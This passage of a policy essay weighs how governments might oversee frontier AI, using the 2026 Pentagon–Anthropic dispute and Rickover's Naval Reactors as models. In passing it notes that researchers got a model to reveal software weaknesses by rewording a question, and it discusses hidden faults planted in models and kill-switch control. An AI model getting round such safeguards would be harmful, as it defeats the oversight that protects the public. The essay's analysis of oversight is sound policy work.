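Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts split. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and both bans, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation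 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

The pressure could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing one contract. An executive expected the company to lose more than $150 million in annual revenue at once, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The company feared losing billions if military contractors had to stop using Claude. But other customers made up for much of this. Quartz reports that Claude downloads rose 51 percent over the weekend that Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal, and that Anthropic soon had more than twice as many million-dollar-a-year clients as in February.

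The Department of War found replacements fairly quickly. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models. It could switch suppliers faster than the Navy could switch shipyards, but switching gave it no say in how any supplier trained its models.

### Power without engineers

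The department also lacked a good way to check whether its fears were justified. It first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Evidence in Lin's court showed that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it, or see how the military used it. To change the model's behavior, the company would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

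The department's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivery. The appeals court accepted this argument, and Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

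Government engineers who had followed the training could have answered some of these questions, though nobody can yet rule out every hidden fault. Without such engineers, the department had to decide whether to trust the company's managers.

In June the Commerce Department used a stronger power. It barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal software weaknesses by rewording a question, and had told the White House. Amazon is a big investor in Anthropic and also sells rival models. Anthropic called the problem minor and said other companies' models could do the same. Chris Wysopal, a security executive who opposed the order, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding.

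Rickover could also stop a design, but the laboratory received a written reply that several engineers had reviewed, and could object to it. Wysopal's complaint suggests that the export order lacked this process. The order shows that the government already has enough power to stop a model, but it would need a technical office to use that power well.

### Where lasting power could come from

A government could build its own computers and pay companies to train separate models on them. It would own the site and the equipment, as it does at Bettis, while the companies kept their commercial work. Anthropic already makes a separate line of models for national security users. But the office would control only the models trained for the government, and the companies might sell more capable ones to everyone else.

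Legislation could give an AI office power over both government and commercial work. In the 1940s, the government's power over reactors came partly from the Atomic Energy Act, which gave it ownership of the fuel. Congress could similarly require the office's approval for any training run above a certain size, whoever paid for it. The office would then be a regulator as well as a customer, and its power would not shrink as commercial sales grew.

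Forcing an unwilling company to do the work would probably go badly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years at an AI company to imagine the government forcing one to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, several senior researchers resign, and investors lose confidence. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

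This thought experiment may exaggerate how fragile these companies are. Anthropic kept growing through months of conflict, though nobody forced it to build anything. Rickover had a similar problem at Knolls, where legal control did not make General Electric cooperative. A public project would do better to hire companies that wanted the work.

### Hiring people who could say no

Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers at headquarters in 2003. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had more than 100 technical staff within about two years, so an office of the right size seems possible. The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had a staff in the dozens. The leading developers each employ thousands of people.

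The difference in pay is much greater. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary American civil service scale stops just below $200,000. jhallard reports that Meta has offered some researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and $20 million is about a hundred times the top of the federal scale.

An office would not need many people. If it paid 300 engineers $1 million each, the total of $300 million a year would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the next 12 months. A government that could afford the project could also pay these salaries, but Congress would have to let hundreds of officials earn more than twice as much as the president.

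Some good people would work for the government for less pay. jhallard writes that a surprising share of the most important researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission and the problems they work on than about money. Rickover attracted ambitious engineers in much the same way. But much of a researcher's wealth may be in shares of the company that the office would judge, so researchers who joined the office would have to sell those shares.

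Both institutes have relied mainly on voluntary agreements to test models, so Anthropic could release one in September without giving it to the British testers. They also usually see a model when it is nearly finished, whereas Naval Reactors works with the designers from the start. The office would need the right to see training plans, failed experiments and staff objections.

To close the gap as Rickover's schools did, a government school would need its own computers, because students can't learn much about training models without training some. For a final project, they could look for a fault that the instructors had hidden in a model, much as students at Bettis design a reactor. A year of this training might well produce competent reviewers.

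The school would be less likely to produce leading researchers. According to jhallard, there is no settled method for training a frontier model. Experiments sometimes work for reasons that nobody understands, and a few people's knowledge can determine which company is ahead. The school would need to borrow teachers from the developers and constantly rewrite its courses.

Secrecy would also slow recruitment. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months of vetting, long enough for companies to replace their models several times. Premise 4 is therefore plausible, but only if a legislature is willing to change the law on both approval and pay, because the government could not gain the power and staff through purchasing alone.

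### Rival designs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for full government direction in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the U.S. government to create a single national project once officials understood AI's military importance. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies, and that executives should not command something so powerful. He suggested that the companies might join through defense contracts or a joint venture, an arrangement that would be much like the one at Bettis and Knolls.

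The government could instead increase its control step by step, an approach sometimes called soft nationalization. It could first require reports on large training runs, then place permanent officials inside the companies, require approval for certain customers or uses, and finally take seats on the boards. This would be cheaper than a takeover and easier to reverse. This approach also resembles what happened in 2026, when one company faced contract terms, a blacklisting and an export order within four months. The main danger, as that history shows, is that officials in different departments may each use the power they have, with nobody responsible for the result.

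Philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave ownership with investors. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies. The host government would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development until the company met them. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, which might spread its data centers across several countries to make seizure harder.

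Bostrom argues that world share ownership would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American project, because 95.8 percent of people are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

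The difference is fairly small, and it measures ownership better than control. Anthropic's founders and trustees would keep most of the voting power after its share sale, so a foreign investor could own part of the company with almost no influence over it. Bostrom's model allows several classes of shares, but he would ideally want both votes and profits to be widely spread.

| Design | Owner of the developers | Who can stop a model | Main risk |
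|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Companies or the state, under government direction | The project's leaders | One government gains too much power |
| Gradual control | Investors | Several agencies, each in its own area | Inconsistent decisions |
| Global investment | Investors worldwide | The company or the host government | Founders or large investors dominate |
| Office like Naval Reactors | Companies, working under contract | The director | The director is wrong or abuses the job |

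All four designs need public officials who can tell whether a model is safe enough. In Bostrom's, the government would need engineers to judge a company's work before it could sensibly halt it. In Aschenbrenner's, the project would need some engineers who did not come from the companies. A technical office could therefore be useful under any of these designs, including those that leave the companies in private hands.

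### What success would cost

Premise 5 is that the benefits of such an office would outweigh its drawbacks. The most obvious drawback is delay. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026, so a review that added seven months would eliminate it. Naval Reactors never faced the risk that a less careful American company would launch a better submarine first. A safety review is meant to cause some delay, but the delay is easier to accept if competitors face a review too.

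A more serious drawback is the power one official would hold. Rickover controlled reactors, but he did not decide where a submarine went or what it attacked. A general-purpose model can be used for intelligence, policing, propaganda and weapons, and a director who controlled its training could influence all of them. Bostrom warns that such systems could help someone stage a coup. Someone other than the director should therefore decide what an approved model is used for, and a court or an outside board should be able to review the director's decisions.

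Legal limits may not be enough to restrain the government. Congress required the Defense Secretary, before excluding a supplier, to find in writing that no milder measure was available. Lin found nothing in the records to show which milder measures Hegseth had considered. In a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyers now argue that the appeals court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the case, but other companies have also told the courts they fear similar treatment.

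Secrecy would make abuse harder to find. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. An AI office would have good reason to guard a trained model, because a thief could copy the whole product. It would have much less reason to hide how many models it had refused or its general grounds for refusing them.

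The government would also be both the customer and the judge of safety. This worked better than one might expect at Naval Reactors, partly because the Navy suffers if its own reactors fail. A department that used AI to watch the public would not bear the harm itself. And in the Anthropic dispute, the company wanted stricter limits and the customer objected.

An independent director, a public official with no shares in Anthropic, could have improved that situation by ruling that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons. But a director whom Hegseth could dismiss might have ordered the company to remove the limits. Premise 5 is therefore much easier to accept if the office only judges whether a model is reliable than if it also decides what the government may do with it. Legislatures and courts should settle the rules on surveillance.

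### An office answerable to several states

Several governments might share an office so that no single government could control the most capable AI. The naval agreements with Britain and Australia offer little guidance, because each government kept its own propulsion office.

The partners would first have to agree on a director. In the United States, two secretaries must agree to appoint the director of Naval Reactors or to remove one early. If five governments each had a veto, they might leave the job empty for months, or be unable to remove someone who had failed. They could require four votes to appoint a director and only three to dismiss one, but the country with most of the companies and computers would probably insist on a veto.

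That country's law would also bind the contractors, regardless of the treaty's terms. An American order like the one in June could prevent the office's own British or French inspectors from using the model they were supposed to check. Congress would need to exempt them and make the office's refusals enforceable in American courts. The other members would need similar laws for any data centers on their territory. Because two American courts disagreed about parallel actions against Anthropic, the treaty should also name one court to settle disputes.

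Bostrom suggests ways to make a host government's promises more credible. If some of the data centers were abroad, other governments could seize them as a last resort. Engineers might also design the computers so that a set number of governments, perhaps three out of five, could switch them off together. These measures could stop a project that one government had taken over, but they would not help the partner governments run it well.

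A shared office would be slower than a national one, and more people would know its secrets. It would also lack the single responsible official whom Rickover thought essential. Bostrom doubts that powerful governments would accept a fully international project, and notes that no international organization is known to run a frontier AI effort today. But the partners would have less reason to race one another, and a government that wanted to use the model against its own citizens or a partner would have to get past inspectors it had not appointed.

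A more modest version would let each government keep its own office and require two offices to approve a model before any partner used it. Each director would still answer to one government, and no director could approve a dangerous model alone.
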